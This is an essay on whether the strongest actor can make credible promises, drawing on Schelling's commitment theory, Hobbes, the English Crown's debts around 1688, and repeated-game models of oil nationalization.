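# Whether the strongest actor can bind itself when no one else can enforce its promise

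## Schelling's theory of commitment and the case for an outside enforcer

In game and bargaining theory, a commitment is a step an actor takes now to remove a later option or make it less attractive, so that others can predict what the actor will do. People commit themselves when they sign contracts, post bonds or hand a decision to an agent with fixed instructions. States use treaties and constitutions to commit themselves, and companies use charters and public pledges. The modern theory comes mainly from the American economist Schelling (1960), whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* develops it through examples of house sales, wage talks, kidnappings and nuclear threats.

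Most commitment devices depend on someone other than the person making the commitment. A contract binds because a court will award damages for a breach, and a bond binds because its holder will keep the money. This is a problem for an actor strong enough to ignore everyone else, such as a king who appoints the judges, a ruling party that can rewrite the constitution or, most recently, a company or state whose lead in artificial intelligence leaves nobody able to hold it to its word. An outside enforcer is anyone other than the promiser whose response makes breaking the promise impossible or damaging to the promiser. If self-binding always requires one, a promise from an actor this strong is only as reliable as its future wish to keep it. Whether self-binding does always require an outside enforcer depends a good deal on what the enforcer must be able to do.

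### How giving up an option can pay

A person can gain by giving up options when someone else's choice depends on what he is expected to do. Someone choosing alone usually has no reason to give them up, since he can just ignore the ones he dislikes. As Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding treatise of game theory, without having read the treatise itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he watched people use the idea.

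In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house and the seller would accept as little as 16,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and both know it, so the situation does not determine a single price. Whatever price one insists on, the other can reply that the first would surely accept a worse one rather than lose the deal. Suppose they are moving toward 18,000, which would split the 4,000 dollars of gain evenly.

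Now the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000 for the house, and he shows the seller the contract. At a price of 18,000 the house would cost him 23,000 in all, so he would lose 3,000 by buying it. Even at 16,001 he would lose 1,001. The seller can therefore work out that he is not bluffing when he says he won't pay more than 16,000. She sells at that price, unless she is angry enough to keep the house out of spite, and the buyer gains the whole 4,000 without paying the forfeit.

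The bet works only if it is large enough. With a forfeit of only 3,000 dollars, the buyer would still have paid up to 17,000, and the seller would have asked for that. By the same arithmetic, the 5,000-dollar bet stops working if the house comes to be worth more than 21,000 to the buyer. A penalty that is large enough at signing can therefore become too small later, even if the contract hasn't changed.

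The commitment works only if the third party is willing and able to collect, which in practice requires a court to enforce the debt. If the buyer could ignore it, the seller would keep asking 18,000. The third party must also refuse to release the buyer, and Schelling saw how easily this could fail. The seller can offer him a modest sum for the release and threaten to sell at 16,000 if he refuses. The third party gets nothing from a sale at 16,000, so he gains by accepting even 100 dollars. Once he accepts, the bet no longer binds the buyer, and the price can again go as high as 20,000. To prevent this, the buyer can make the third party harder to reach or persuade. He might bet with so many people that gathering them would cost too much, or deal with a firm whose whole business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating.

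The tactic has other limits. If the seller has meanwhile bound herself not to take less than 19,000, there is no sale and both lose. Although the book is known as a Cold War text, Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces the idea to foreign aid negotiations between allies who expected to reach some agreement. He questions how smoothly it carries over to enemies, who may not see negotiation as the normal way to deal with each other.

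### Threats, promises and the last move

The house bet commits the buyer regardless of what the seller does, whereas threats and promises depend on the other party's conduct. Schelling defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something if the other party misbehaves, even though one would plainly prefer not to when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, because calling the police is in his interest anyway. A man who says he will blow up himself and his companion unless the companion shuts the window is making a threat, and the companion will not believe it unless the man has left himself no choice. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can insist on it or waive it, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody with a reason to cheat.

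Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, observes that a threat burdens its maker only if it fails, while a promise burdens its maker only if it succeeds. A government can threaten war for forty years and never fight if the threat works, but it has to deliver on a promise every time the promise works. Threats and promises also differ in who wants to escape the commitment. After a threat has failed, both sides would be glad to forget it. After a promise has worked, the other party has already done his share and wants the promise kept, so only the promiser wants out. An actor that is serious about promising should therefore want to give the other side a way to make it keep its word.

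Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, along with the right to sue. The right to be sued is the power to make a promise, because nobody lends money to, or signs a contract with, a party whom no court can reach. Schelling's example of someone without this power is a prisoner whose kidnapper has lost his nerve and would like to free him. The prisoner would gladly swear silence, but neither of them can find a way to hold him to the oath once he is freed. As a desperate measure, Schelling suggests that the prisoner commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who would then have something to reveal if the prisoner talked. The prisoner has to keep his promise only after he has escaped the kidnapper's power, and the strongest actor's promises raise the same kind of problem.

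A two-move game is enough to state the problem exactly. A lender can lend 100 dollars or keep it. If he lends it, a borrower turns it into 150 and then chooses either to repay the 120 she promised or to keep all 150. The table shows each party's gain or loss, first with no court and then with a court that makes a defaulter pay the 120 plus 30 in costs.

| What happens | Lender, no court | Borrower, no court | Lender, with court | Borrower, with court |
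|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender keeps his money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lender lends, borrower repays | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Lender lends, borrower defaults | −100 | 150 | 20 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such a tree by working backward from the last decision. With no court, the borrower who already has the money compares 30 with 150 and defaults. The lender foresees this, compares a loss of 100 with nothing, and keeps his money. Both would have preferred a loan that was repaid, but the borrower's promise can't secure one because it doesn't change her payoffs when repayment is due. The court changes only the bottom row of the table, where default now leaves her with 0. Repayment still leaves her with 30, so she repays, the lender lends, and the court never has to act. Any penalty above 120 would have the same effect.

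The German economist Reinhard Selten formalized this reasoning as subgame perfection, which requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the others' both in the whole game and in every part of it that begins at a later decision. Myerson's (2009) *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* traces this step back to Schelling. Selten had noted in 1964 that Schelling asked how people commit themselves to promises or threats, whereas the cooperative game theory of the day had assumed that they could.

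An unenforced promise like the borrower's fails even an older test that an empty threat can pass. That test, Nash equilibrium, requires only that no player could gain by changing his own strategy while the others keep to theirs. An empty threat can pass because a threat that works never has to be carried out, which is why Selten's stricter requirement was needed to rule such threats out. The borrower's promise fails because if the lender believes it and lends, the borrower does better by defaulting.

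All of this assumes that the borrower's choice to repay or default has no later consequences for her. If she will want another loan next year, she has more to lose by defaulting than the table shows.

### Hobbes on the sovereign's promise

The argument that the strongest actor cannot bind itself is three centuries older than game theory. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Hobbes began with people so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or "by confederacy with others". Because no one is safe, they set up a sovereign, one person or an assembly, with the power to make everyone keep agreements. In chapter 26, Hobbes argued that the sovereign is not bound by its own laws. It can repeal any law that gets in its way, and an actor that can be free whenever it likes is already free. He concluded that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", because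 whoever can bind can also release.

Hobbes rejected the obvious solution of setting a judge over the sovereign with power to punish it. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he argued that the judge would then be the real sovereign, so a third party would have to stand ready to punish the judge, and so on without end. He also opposed sharing the power between king and parliament. He listed the belief that sovereign power may be divided as one of the doctrines that dissolve a state.

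The argument concerns an actor bound only to itself, but a sovereign who borrows is bound to a creditor, and only the creditor has the right to waive the debt. The sovereign therefore still owes the money, but no one has the power to enforce the creditor's right. Talk of release tends to hide this distinction between right and power. The step from "can repeal the law" to "was free all along" also ignores the consequences of repeal. A king who can cancel his debts by decree, but will then find no one to lend to him, is free to cancel them roughly as anyone is free to harm himself. The regress also assumes that enforcement comes from above, but two bodies that can harm each other do not need a third above them.

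People who think self-binding is possible usually cite Ulysses. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, used lines from the *Odyssey* as the epigraph to his essay on self-control. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song keeps sailors from ever going home. So he plugs his men's ears with wax, has them lash him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he does beg, two of them add more rope.

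Ulysses at the mast is a poor example of binding oneself, because his crew held him. If he had been alone in the boat with the knot in reach, he would have untied it. Although he was their captain, the plan needed men who would follow his earlier order over his later one and who had the numbers to do it. The wax protected them from the song, but it also kept them from hearing him plead for release, much as the third party in the house sale is unavailable to change the agreement.

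### A strong and a weak reading

Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, mentions dieters who have their jaws wired shut and smokers who carry no cigarettes. Both have made a commitment, but only the dieter has put himself in someone else's power, because he cannot eat a steak until someone removes the wire. The smoker can still smoke if he puts up with the nuisance and small humiliation of asking other people for each cigarette.

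The claim that commitment needs an outsider can be read in the same two ways. On the strong reading, an actor can bind itself only if someone else can coerce it. On the weak reading, it is enough that someone's response to a breach would outweigh what the actor gains from it. Schelling lists agreements that hold without any authority, though a few pages earlier he can seem to support the strong reading when he writes that enforcement takes "some authority somewhere to punish or coerce", together with the ability to tell whether punishment is due.

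In a footnote, Schelling quotes an old history of India on the Bhats and Charans, bards whom people in the west of the country revered as sacred. They guaranteed agreements between chiefs, and even agreements with the government, though they had almost no soldiers. If a chief broke his word, the guarantor would gash his own limbs, and if that failed he would stab himself to the heart or behead his own child. Disgrace and the dread of causing such bloodshed generally made even the most obstinate chiefs comply. The chief had good reason to keep the agreement even though he was stronger than the bard and nobody coerced him.

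If the strong reading were correct, the strongest actor could not bind itself, since by definition no one can coerce it. On the weak reading, whether it can bind itself depends on what it still wants from other people. But nearly every breach annoys someone, so the weak reading can never be proved wrong if any sign of disapproval counts as enforcement. It is informative only when its defender can name who would respond to a breach, what they would do, and why that would hurt the promiser more than keeping the promise would.

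Outsiders have three main ways to enforce a promise. One is coercion, which the court and Ulysses's crew supply. It works in a single act, even on a promiser who no longer needs anyone, but the enforcer must be the stronger party when the promise is broken. Being stronger when it was made is not enough. This is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that deters an actor today may be trivial once that actor is far stronger.

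A weak party can punish a strong one for breaking a promise by refusing future dealings, as long as the strong one wants something the weak one can withhold. Schelling argues that many agreements hold only because each side would lose later bargains worth more than what it would gain by cheating now. When no later bargains are expected, the parties can sometimes create them. For example, if two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, each is tempted to let the other pay first and then back out. If they instead take turns giving small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to continue.

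The weak can constrain a stronger actor by refusing together to obey, which is a use of the confederacy that Hobbes feared. Schelling imagines twenty men held up by one man with a gun and six bullets. Together they can overpower him if they accept six losses, and if they can credibly threaten to do so, he may surrender without firing. He survives by keeping them from acting together. If he announces that he will shoot any two who talk, or that whoever moves first will be shot first, nobody wants to begin. Schelling thought such games might explain the power of an unpopular despot and the conditions for a successful mutiny. A despot's strength is mostly the obedience of others, so he is bound to the extent that they can all stop obeying at the same moment. To do that, they need a signal that game theorists call a focal point, which is a rule or fact so prominent that people expect one another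 to act on it without further agreement.

However the outsiders respond, they have to be able to recognise a breach. If a country agrees to raise its exports "as much as possible", no one can show that it did not. Schelling therefore advises tying commitments to visible acts and leaving little room for judgment, even if the resulting line is arbitrary. He also notes that a negotiator who has decided to give way looks for a reinterpretation under which he is still keeping his word. If its pledge is vague, a strong actor may therefore never need to break it openly.

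### Two proposed exceptions

The weak reading would be false if some promise held although no other person's response mattered. There are two candidates.

One way to make a commitment without an outside enforcer is to use a device that nobody can undo. Slantchev gives a numerical example in which two sides in a crisis each choose whether to escalate. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, each gets −5. In the outcome he considers most reasonable, each side escalates one time in five, disaster follows in 4 per cent of cases, and the second side's average payoff is −0.2. The second side does better if it can first burn the bridge behind its army in full view of the other, so that it can no longer back down. The first side then gets −1 if it backs down and −5 if it escalates, so it backs down and the second side gets 1. No court or lender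 has to enforce the commitment, because the army cannot retreat across the river.

That is a threat, but the same method can make a promise credible. Schelling notes that two countries that want to agree not to make military use of an island may have to destroy its usefulness. He also recalls a speculation from the first years of the atomic age that the earth's atmosphere could withstand only a limited number of nuclear explosions. Someone proposed openly setting off all but one of them. After that, any power that used even one bomb would destroy itself along with everyone else, so the strongest power would be as constrained as the weakest.

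Such devices are hard to find outside thought experiments. An "irreversible" step is usually one that the actor cannot reverse with its present abilities, and an actor that grows stronger may later be able to undo it. Automatic systems are also dangerous. As Slantchev points out, a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a falling satellite, and adding a person to catch such errors restores some of the discretion the machine was meant to remove. In Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", the threatener uses a similar risk by letting the danger of disaster rise without fully controlling whether it happens.

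The promiser's own values can also make a promise binding. Schelling imagines a society in which some people belong to a cult that treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, the members have a large advantage over everybody else, because others know that a member who names a final price won't change it. A member is deterred from lying by his conscience, or by his belief about what would happen to him, even though no outsider would penalize him.

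Economists have been reluctant to rely on good values, and not only out of cynicism. Myerson gives a methodological reason. A theorist who may assume any preferences can "solve" every problem of power by assuming that the powerful love justice, which leaves institutions with nothing to do. This is a reason not to assume good values, but it does not show that nobody has them. A more practical difficulty is that values are hard to see from outside. Schelling remarks that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court as a hostage may be unable to dispel the suspicion that he never liked her. A rival or the public will find it no easier to tell whether a government or a company cares about its principles. Values can also change, or the people who hold them can leave and be replaced, which is the type shift problem.

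In his discussion of promises, Schelling once comes close to the case of an actor about to become stronger than everyone else. He writes that a nation known to be on the verge of acquiring an absolutely potent weapon for surprise attack may have good reason to forswear it, because otherwise an enemy may strike in desperation while it still can. The nation would have to forswear the weapon unilaterally and in a way the enemy could believe. Schelling adds "if there is any possible way to do so", then turns to how to define a promise.

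## The English Crown and its creditors, 1672 to the 1690s

Early in 1672 Charles II of England needed more ships to fight the Dutch. He had already borrowed heavily from London's goldsmith-bankers, who held notes entitling them to repayment out of future taxes. He now asked them for another large loan. According to MoneyWeek's *The king's run-in with his bankers*, they refused, and the king's five main advisers persuaded him to suspend interest and repayment on what he already owed them. This was the Stop of the Exchequer (the royal treasury). The debt was slightly over £1 million, about a year's tax revenue, according to Palgrave's *Exploring Economic History*. The suspension was officially temporary, and the Crown later replaced the bankers' notes with long-term loans. But much of the interest on those loans was still unpaid when Charles's brother James II lost the throne in 1688.

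Treasury records on British History Online show that Charles II kept repaying private lenders who were not bankers after the Stop. One of them, Peter Blackwell, had lent in August 1670 and got £60 back within six months of the Stop. The records' editor rejects the popular story that Charles II seized cash the bankers had left in the Exchequer for safekeeping. Charles I's government had done something similar in 1640, when it took £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London.

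The Stop gave Charles II ready money, but he paid for it over the rest of his reign. According to British History Online's *Calendar of Treasury Books, Volume 4, 1672-1675* (1909), he lost the yearly income from the fee farms (perpetual rents owed to the Crown) that he sold, and he took on the interest due on the bankers' debt.

### Why an all-powerful king borrows badly

The bankers had no one to enforce the king's promise, because he paid the judges and could dismiss them. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law 2005) compares a sovereign in this position to a God who is asked to make a stone too heavy for him to lift. If a king can make and unmake any law, he can unmake the law that says he must repay. This is Hobbes's argument about release applied to a loan. Lenders know the king can do this, so they charge him more to borrow.

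Suppose a lender can safely earn 4 per cent, the rate Holland was then paying on long-term loans, and thinks the king will repay nothing with probability *p*. Lending to the king is worthwhile only at an interest rate *r* for which (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) is at least 1.04. The king must therefore pay about 6 per cent if *p* is 2 per cent, and 30 per cent if *p* is 20 per cent.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) reports these same two rates, 6 and 30 percent, as the ends of the range the English Crown was paying just before 1688. The match is only illustrative, since real lenders feared delay more often than total loss. Even at these rates, the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods. One likely reason is that raising the rate also raises the risk of default, because a king who must repay 130 for every 100 he borrowed has more reason to default than one who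 must repay 106. At some point no rate is high enough and lenders refuse, as the bankers did in 1672.

Charles could in principle have got around this by always paying, so that lenders came to trust him, but his Stuart predecessors had seldom tried. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 and repaid the principal in 1628. Historians call this a "forced loan", because the Crown obtained most such loans by threats. It was still raising money this way two years before the Civil War.

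North and Weingast think a good reputation would not have been enough. Rulers of the period were often at war, and a king who may lose his throne this year cares little about the loan terms he will get next year. He is therefore most likely to default when he most needs money. A ruler can also stop needing a particular lender. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

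### What changed after 1688

James II turned on his own supporters after crushing the opposition, and the two sides joined to remove him. Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary and rearranged the government's powers at the same time. North and Weingast argue that four changes made the Crown's debts safe.

Parliament took control of government finances. It had the sole right to raise new taxes, it cut back the Crown's independent income, and it soon gained the right to audit what the Crown spent. Parliament now passed a new tax with each long-term government loan and reserved the proceeds for the interest, so the king no longer decided each year whether to pay. In 1698 the government added a separate fund to cover any shortfall in these taxes.

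Judges now served during good behaviour rather than at the king's pleasure, and only a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses of Parliament could remove them. The special courts through which earlier kings had enforced their own proclamations were gone. A creditor could therefore bring a claim against the government before a judge whom the government could not dismiss for ruling against it.

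The Bank of England, founded in 1694, gave the Crown's creditors an organisation. The government wanted to borrow £1.2 million and invited subscribers to the loan to incorporate as a bank. They took up a third of the loan on the first day and all of it within about two weeks. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. As the historian Macaulay observed, the Bank would have had to stop payment at once if the government had stopped paying it interest. In 1672 Charles could stop paying the bankers and go on paying Peter Blackwell, but a king who defaulted on the Bank would have disabled the institution through which he expected to borrow next.

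The threat of another deposition underpinned all this. The English had removed two kings within fifty years, and the Declaration of Rights set out what conduct would justify removing a third. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, adds that because new laws forbade the Crown to keep an army without Parliament's assent, a king who meant to use force would have had to break the law early, while his opponents still had time to organise. Weingast later put more weight on how the Revolution coordinated support for rights that Parliament had long claimed.

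The government's debt then grew faster than would have been possible under the Stuarts. It rose from about £1 million in 1688, or 2 to 3 per cent of national income, to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40 per cent. Most of the money went to a war against France. The table shows North and Weingast's debt figures beside the interest rates on loans from about the same dates.

| Debt | Interest rate on new loans |
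|---|---|
| £1.1 million (1688) | 6 to 30%, short-term only |
| £8.4 million (1695) | 14% (1693) |
| £16.7 million (1697) | 6.3% (1697) |
| £54.0 million (1720) | 5% (1721) |
| £51.4 million (1730) | 3% (1731) |

Greater government demand for loans should, on its own, have raised interest rates. North and Weingast infer from the falling rates that lenders had become more willing to lend, and they attribute this to the fact that the Crown could no longer change the terms unilaterally. The Crown could borrow far more because it had lost the power to default when it liked. That power had been useful to Charles in 1672, but it had made English kings pay higher interest on every loan, including the ones they meant to repay.

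### Whether the king bound himself

North and Weingast write that the reforms "were forced, often violently, upon the Crown". James II opposed limits on the Crown and lost his throne, so this can hardly be a case of a ruler binding himself, though people who cite North and Weingast often describe it that way.

William is a harder case, since he accepted the limits along with the throne and got something in return. Parliament agreed to give the government enough revenue to live on, and he got his war against France. But the power of others, rather than his own consent, kept him to those limits afterwards. If he had decided in 1695 to stop paying the Bank, Parliament could have refused him taxes, he could not have dismissed the judges, and he might eventually have lost the throne as James had.

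The Crown's opponents also had to be strong enough to hold it to its promises. North and Weingast think the opposition would probably have lost if the English Crown had possessed a standing army, as the French and Spanish crowns did, and they say that the Crown nearly won even without one. England in the 1690s therefore does not show that the strongest actor can make a believable promise, because the Crown became a good borrower after its claim to be above everyone else had failed. The case does count against Hobbes's warning that dividing sovereign power dissolves the state, since the English divided it and could then pay for nine years of war.

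### How much of this the evidence supports

North and Weingast's article also claims that the Revolution made all private property safer, not only the Crown's debts. If so, people should have accepted lower returns on private investments after 1688, because they were less likely to lose what they had invested. In 1996 the economic historian Gregory Clark checked the returns from 1540 onward on farmland and on rent charges, which are fixed yearly payments secured on land, and found no break at the Revolution. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, also conclude that secure property rights did not suddenly emerge in 1688. This part of the thesis looks wrong. But Clark's result does not refute the argument about royal debt, because a landowner under Charles II could think his farm safe and still refuse to lend to the king.

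Sussman and Yafeh dispute that argument. Their *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (2006) found that the cost of British government debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved together with Dutch ones, which suggests that causes common to both countries contributed substantially to the later fall. Britain also paid no less to borrow than European states that protected property less well. Their earlier discussion paper, *Constitutions and Commitment*, which reuses North and Weingast's title, even found that the risk premium on British debt rose in the decades after 1688.

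This is a serious problem for the view that the fall from 14 to 3 per cent was a prompt market response to a better constitution, but less of a problem for the claim that lenders trusted the new government more than the old one. A state that multiplies its debt sixteenfold during a major war would normally expect to pay much more to borrow, and lenders in the 1690s also had to consider that the new regime might not last. If James had come back, he would have had little reason to honour the debts his enemies had taken on to keep him out.

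A better test would hold the debt fixed and change only the regime. The Stop of the Exchequer allows this because investors kept trading the debt that Charles II had frozen. *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market* (2019) calculates the yields on that debt from 1677 to 1705. Payments had lapsed for years by the time Parliament authorised their resumption. The yield then fell below its level in the years when Charles had been paying, and soon came close to the return on other investments. Any borrower's debt gains value when payments resume, but that does not explain why the yield was lower under Parliament than when Charles was also paying. This is only one debt, though distrust of the Crown should have been greatest among its holders.

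Other critics doubt that the constitution changed much. The Bill of Rights of 1689 mostly repeated old claims about taxation, and Parliament had legally controlled all taxes since 1660. Cox accepts this but points out that many dictators today rule countries whose legislatures control taxation on paper. He thinks the important change was that Parliament began granting taxes for short periods. James II had the main customs revenue for life, while William got it for six months, then another six, and then for terms of one, four and five years.

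Cox measures the difference by the share of a king's income that Parliament could threaten to end. William and Mary's revenue averaged about £2.9 million a year, of which he treats about £0.7 million as permanent. The other £2.2 million could lapse within a year. Discounted at 10 per cent for the delay, it is worth about £2.0 million, or 69 per cent of the total. The same calculation for James II gives 7 per cent. Parliament was then willing to grant much more, since it could stop if the king misused the money. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700. This is probably the firmest evidence of rapid change. It also shifts the explanation from the king's promises to creditors toward his dependence on Parliament, which he had to satisfy each time a grant ran out.

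None of this explains why Parliament kept paying. Law observes that the settlement moved the paradox from the Crown to Parliament, which can repeal any law it passes and so cannot bind its successors. North and Weingast answer that new spending needed the agreement of Crown and Parliament, that the courts were independent, and that the people who owned wealth had representatives who could block a default. The last point depends on who wins elections. The political scientist David Stasavage compared the government's borrowing costs with the party in power and found them lower under the Whigs, whose supporters included many of the government's creditors, than under the Tories, who drew more support from landowners paying the land tax. The Whigs' long period of dominance began in 1715, only two years after a long war with France had ended, so it is hard to say how much of the later fall in rates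 came from Whig control and how much from peace. But if Stasavage is right, lenders considered the make-up of the House of Commons as well as its powers, and Parliament was a safer borrower when more of its members answered to its creditors, even though its legal right to cancel the debt had not changed.

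## Oil contracts and nationalization: promises kept for the sake of future dealings

A government that wants a foreign company to develop its oil will promise stable taxes and secure ownership for decades. The company can walk away before it drills, so the government has reason to offer good terms. Once the company has sunk its money into wells and pipelines that it cannot move, the government can raise the tax or take the field. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In December 2006, for example, Shell had to sell a controlling stake in Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project in Russia's far east, to the state gas company Gazprom after a Russian environmental agency threatened to withdraw the project's licence.

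If the government breaks an oil contract, the company has no higher authority to turn to. As the economists Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin point out in VoxEU's *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. They quote BP's chief executive of the time as saying that his business has no such thing as "a contract that is not renegotiated". London's bankers had the same problem with Charles II. But the government will want the company's investment and technical skill again. If it expects to lose more by going without them than it would gain by seizing the field, it will keep its word even though nobody can force it to. Economists call such a deal a self-enforcing agreement.

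### How much the future must count

The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The government receives R each year that the company invests and the government leaves it alone. It receives a larger amount, T, in the year it seizes the company. The company then never invests again, and the government receives P, which is less than R, every year after that.

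The government also cares less about later years than about this one. Its discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. If it keeps its promise for ever, the whole stream is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If it seizes the field now, it gets T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

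R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A government that seizes the field gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Even a very impatient government would decline that trade, since a discount factor of 0.5 means valuing 100 dollars next year at only 50 today.

Suppose the government trains its own engineers and builds up its own oil company, so that P rises to 2.8. Seizure still gains 2 this year but now costs only 0.2 a year afterwards, and the threshold rises to 2/2.2, or about 0.91. At P = 3 the threshold is 1, which no discount factor below 1 can reach. The company's threat to leave then fails because the government loses nothing when the company goes, even though the threat itself and the government's honesty and patience are unchanged. This is the power shift problem again, and it is worse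 here than in the house sale, because the buyer could at least have made the forfeit larger, while the company is already threatening to withdraw completely.

The agreement also fails if both sides know when it will end. Suppose the field will run dry after ten years and the two will have no dealings afterwards. In year ten the government has no later investment to lose, so it takes whatever it can. The company foresees this and invests nothing that year. The government then has nothing to gain in year ten by behaving well in year nine, so it will cheat in year nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement never starts, even though both sides would have profited from it for a decade. Game theorists call this unraveling. It doesn't happen if the end is uncertain, because there is always some chance of another year to protect, and that chance becomes part of δ.

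The two problems are closely related, because if everyone knows that the government will do just as well alone from 2040, it will have no reason to keep its promise from then on, and 2039 becomes the last round. So the company's trouble begins well before the government has outgrown it. Two parties who want an agreement to survive would have to stop P from rising for either of them, for instance by growing at the same pace.

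### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested this by having pairs of people play the game for money, with a known probability of another round after each one. That probability serves as δ. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from fifteen such papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects.

Roth and Murnighan (1978), the first experimenters, found only a modest effect. Their subjects played a single repeated game against a programmed opponent. In later experiments, people played many games in a row and could learn from one to the next. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the later results to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have seen if their subjects had gained the same experience. The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperate in the first round of a game. With these payoffs, the formula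 gives a threshold of one third.

| Chance of another round | 1978 experiment | Estimate, first game | Estimate, seventh game | Estimate, fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 19 | 49 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 55 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.895 | 36 | 62 | 69 | 81 |

Beginners hardly respond to the length of the future, but by the fifteenth game the gap between a short future and a long one is about 61 points. Most of the learning in the top row is people discovering that cooperation does not benefit them.

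Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. By the fifteenth game, about 17 per cent cooperated in experiments where the formula rules cooperation out, and only 53 per cent where the formula allows it. One reason is that the formula assumes the other side will start by cooperating. A player who doubts this must also consider a fourth number, S, the payoff from cooperating with someone who cheats. If S = 0 in the earlier example, and a player thinks the other is equally likely to cheat always or to cooperate until cheated, he needs a discount factor of 0.6 rather than 0.5 to risk cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette found 63 per cent cooperation where the payoffs met this stricter test and 20 per cent where they did not. An oil company about to invest billions in a field has a very low S, so it may refuse to invest even in a country whose government would have kept its promises.

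The evidence on unraveling is mixed, and a known end seems to undermine an agreement more slowly than the theory implies. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people cooperated more when the ending was random than when they knew the last round, even though the games had the same expected length. Cooperation typically collapses near a known end, but people often cooperate in the early rounds of such games, which the theory implies they should never do. In one public-good experiment, contributions were no higher under a random ending.

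Dal Bó and Fréchette helped write 40 per cent of the papers they pooled, and those papers supplied almost three quarters of the subjects. They report that their main results also hold in other people's data, which is somewhat reassuring. The data have a more serious limit for a question about the strongest actor, because the players were equals and their payoffs stayed fixed throughout each game, so nobody faced a partner who gradually needed him less. The closest evidence comes from comparing different games, where people cooperated less when the gain from cheating was large relative to R − P. This is at least what the formula would predict, since a higher P shrinks R − P.

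### Seventy-three nationalizations

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin applied the same reasoning to oil. In their 2011 article, *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, they studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. An earlier version covered 73 nationalizations up to 2002, using political scientist Stephen Kobrin's list of expropriations, which the three economists extended. They asked whether a government was more likely to seize foreign oil companies when the price of oil was above its long-run trend and when few institutions could restrain the country's rulers. They measured those restraints with standard scores for democracy and limits on the executive, and compared each country with itself over time so that lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Libya could not produce the result.

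Both effects appeared. Most of the nationalizations came in the 1970s, when oil was very expensive. They almost stopped as the price fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and returned when prices were high again in the 2000s. Within a country, nationalizations were also more likely when its institutions were weaker.

The arithmetic explains the price effect if a boom is temporary. Suppose a government has a discount factor of 0.6 and faces the original payoffs. Seizing the field gains it 2 now but loses it 2 a year afterward. Those later losses are worth 3 to it today, so it keeps its promise. If an unexpected price spike raises the immediate gain to 5 without changing later years, it seizes the field. A government can therefore keep its promise for twenty years and then break it when the price spikes, even though neither party has changed.

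Agreeing in advance to a tax that rises with the oil price would give the government much of the windfall without driving out the company, but Guriev and his colleagues argue that this is also a promise only the government can enforce. The company also doesn't know how much the government would lose from a seizure. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, studied 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries and concluded that, given this uncertainty, even the best possible contract will sometimes end in expropriation. A company that offered enough to deter every government would overpay most of them.

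The finding about institutions is harder to interpret because the scores for democracy and executive limits do not distinguish between two explanations. Checks on a ruler might make the government more patient by forcing it to weigh the interests of people who will still be there in twenty years. That would support the idea that governments keep their promises for the sake of future dealings. Alternatively, a court or parliament might be able to stop the seizure, which would make this another case like England's after 1688.

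### After the gunboats left

Around 1970, as oil prices changed, many oil contracts also lost their outside enforcer, the American, British or French armed forces. When Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, Britain and the United States used their influence and navies to cut its exports, and in 1953 their intelligence services backed the coup that removed Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh. Few developing countries dared to renegotiate with foreign oil companies in the following decade.

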